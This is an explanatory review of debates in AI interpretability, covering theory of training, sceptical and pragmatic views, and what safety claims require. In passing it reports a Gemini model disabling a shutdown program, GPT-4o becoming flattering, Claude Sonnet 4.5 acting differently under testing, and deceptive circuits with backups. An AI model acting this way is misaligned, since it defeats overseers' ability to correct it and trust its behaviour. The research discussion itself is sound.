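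Their argument depends on how far a capacity can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to avoid ever losing. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go well, and any short list would leave much room for improvement. Recognising objects is similar because the world is full of details that do not follow from any rule. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones. A network has to learn such details from its training data, and no short description of the network can contain them all.

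This is a strong argument against a short description of all the information a network stores, but a weaker one against explaining how the network uses that information. A telephone directory is long and its numbers follow no rule, but the method for looking one up can be described in a few lines. Similarly, a language model has to store each state's capital separately, but it could use the same two steps for all of them, first getting from a city to its state and then from the state to its capital.

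Lillicrap and Kording also say that a useful description of trained networks would let programmers write a powerful network without training it. This is a demanding standard, since biologists can explain how a heart pumps blood without being able to build one.

Knowing the code and training data is not enough to explain how a trained network works. During grokking, a network switches from memorising answers to using a general method, even though the code, data and objective stay the same. To explain this change, researchers need a theory of the training process.

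Simon and colleagues describe several results of this kind. One concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the error curves around the current weights. In a network with a single weight w, an error of sw²/2 and a learning rate of η, the sharpness is s, and each training step changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If η is 0.1 and s is 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w changes sign each time but shrinks toward zero, whereas if s is 21, each step multiplies w by −1.1 and the swings grow. The swings grow whenever s is above 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

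In real networks trained on all their examples at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Theorists can largely explain why it stops there, but not why it rises in realistic networks. Researchers have also found that networks without nonlinear functions learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and that ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

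Simon and colleagues present their theory as a complement to mechanistic work, not a replacement for it. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. In their view, a mathematical theory is too low-level to explain by itself what a network's activity means, but it could establish when common assumptions hold, such as that features are directions or that circuits are confined to a few components. It could also explain why training produces the mechanisms that other researchers find. Those discoveries in turn give theorists something to explain, as the waves in modular addition did.

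### The case against looking for mechanisms

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more research into the mechanisms inside AI models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the search for these mechanisms is a mistake, because AI models are complex systems with huge numbers of weakly connected components. They noted that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists do not explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

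Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an advanced model takes up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave almost everything out. It would lose the rare cases in particular, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that more than a decade of research has produced little of lasting value:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most, hardly changed when researchers randomised layers of the model.
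- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different kinds in another dataset.
- Researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders detected harmful intent less well than a simple baseline did, and Google DeepMind gave them lower priority.

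They recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, a top-down approach they call representation engineering. It includes the reading and steering described above. They point out that a real MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

The comparison with other sciences is a reason to choose larger parts, not to stop dividing the network into parts. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks of air instead of molecules, and biologists divide animals into organs and cells. A person also does not have to hold a whole explanation in mind at once, since people can consult it one part at a time.

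The objection about rare cases is more serious, but it also applies to representation engineering. A single direction for honesty is a far shorter description than a circuit, so it probably leaves out more rare cases. The track record is mixed evidence against decomposition. Saliency maps divide the input instead of the network, so their failure does not count against it. The BERT result counts against treating single neurons as parts, an approach most researchers had already abandoned. The months of work spent on a partial result are better evidence for the sceptics.

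One reader of the article questioned its contrast between bottom-up and top-down methods, because the reader's own team had started with individual features and ended with a description of a population. The team had trained a small Llama model on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius and found that 13 of 15 new features had almost no effect when removed one at a time. When they grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the groups had effects two to seven times as large as that of the best single feature.

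Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers such scepticism more generally by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than the organisms biologists study, because people designed and built them and they are closed and deterministic. But complete access does not guarantee a simple description, as Lillicrap and Kording stress. Potts also lists practical benefits. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text, helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer.

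Potts concedes that research on model internals has no comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the change from its behaviour, and developers corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step involved a circuit. The later check of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a partial success, but it relied on a direction, not a circuit.

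### Practical or complete understanding

Researchers who study mechanisms have also disagreed about how much to try to explain. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed with progress on such work, including its own. It now chooses problems that matter for safety, measures its progress on tasks with a clear result, and tries the simplest methods first. One such task is to find a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model.

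The team's study of shutdown shows how simple these methods can be. A Gemini model was solving a series of maths problems when it received a message that it would soon be shut down. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown program. Its written reasoning suggested that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They had explained the behaviour, at least in this situation, without examining the model's activations.

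Leo Gao defends the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares experiments on a model's behaviour to looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which lets a programmer see inside the running program, can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao also thinks a method is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to show signs of trouble before it fails, if researchers understand it.

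Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. A circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, whereas models trained to have few connections do similarly complex tasks with circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons. But Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, and that complete understanding may be impossible.

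A comment on Gao's post argues that to answer any question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. That requires dealing with all of the model's detail, even if the question concerns only a small part. Approximate arguments are difficult too, because self-repair and attention heads that work against the model's answer can mislead researchers.

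The disagreement has continued. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side is right about something important but misses something. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later reply to the DeepMind team, urges researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result. By April 2026, Simon and colleagues were describing the field as split into an ambitious and a pragmatic camp.

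### Which explanation answers which question

Much of the disagreement arises because people ask different questions about a network. The table compares how well each kind of explanation answers four of these questions.

| Explanation | Why does it have the capacity? | Why did it give this output? | What would an intervention change? | What will it do with unfamiliar inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
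| Functional decomposition | Shows how the parts produce it | Can trace the steps | Predicts the effects of altering a part | Predicts well if the parts' rules still apply |
| Population geometry | Shows which distinctions the activity makes | Shows where the activity lay, but often not why | Predicts the effects of steering | Predicts well if directions keep their meaning |
| Statistical theory | Shows what networks of a certain kind can learn | Gives no answer | Predicts the effects of changing size or learning rate | Predicts average error on similar inputs |
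| Training, data and objective | Shows how the network acquired it | Gives at most a partial answer | Predicts some effects of changing the training | Suggests general tendencies |

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can name the capital of the state containing Dallas because its training rewarded accurate predictions of text containing such facts. Its features for Texas and for naming a capital explain why the model answered "Austin" on a particular occasion. The two explanations are compatible, and neither can replace the other.

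Functional decomposition lets researchers predict how a network will respond to unfamiliar inputs, and these predictions can matter for safety. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport weapons scanner that, like CLIP, can be misled by written labels, so a label on a piece of paper might make it miss a weapon.

Population geometry is sometimes a functional decomposition at a coarser grain. A variable that describes a whole population is a functional part only if something else in the system uses it. No single neuron in Claude 3.5 Haiku holds the character count, but the model uses the count to break lines, so it has a function in the capacity, just as a unit or a circuit might. The energy of a Hopfield network also describes the whole population, but no part of the network uses it. The energy explains why the network settles, but it is not a step in the settling process. The number of dimensions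 in the monkeys' brain activity is likewise explanatory, but no part of the brain uses it.

### What a safety claim requires

Finding a mechanism for a behaviour shows one way a model produces it. To show that a model is safe, researchers often need the much stronger claim that nothing else in the model produces the behaviour. Suppose they find a circuit that makes a model give deceptive answers and disable it. The deception may stop on every prompt they try, but a backup could take over, as the backup heads do when the name movers are missing, or other prompts could use a different circuit. Similarly, a low probe reading for deception is reassuring only if the model always uses the direction that the probe reads when it deceives.

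Testing behaviour does not remove the problem. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without failing, researchers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time. At a million requests a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble ordinary use and the model behaves the same way in both, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

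The guarantees that Gross and colleagues proved for small transformers are closer to what we would need to show that a model is safe, because they cover every possible input. Nobody has such a guarantee for the safety of a large language model. Proving one would require defining harmful behaviour precisely, which is much harder than defining the largest of four numbers.

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that superposition and the errors of current tools rule out very confident conclusions, but recommends using interpretability alongside other safeguards. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail in different cases. If two checks each miss one dangerous model in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred when their failures are independent, but the second check adds nothing when they always fail on the same models.

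Nanda said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that developers need such a portfolio, and recommended probes as a simple technique that works. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial tests of behaviour for now, but would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because those tests will eventually fail as the stakes rise and attackers try harder.
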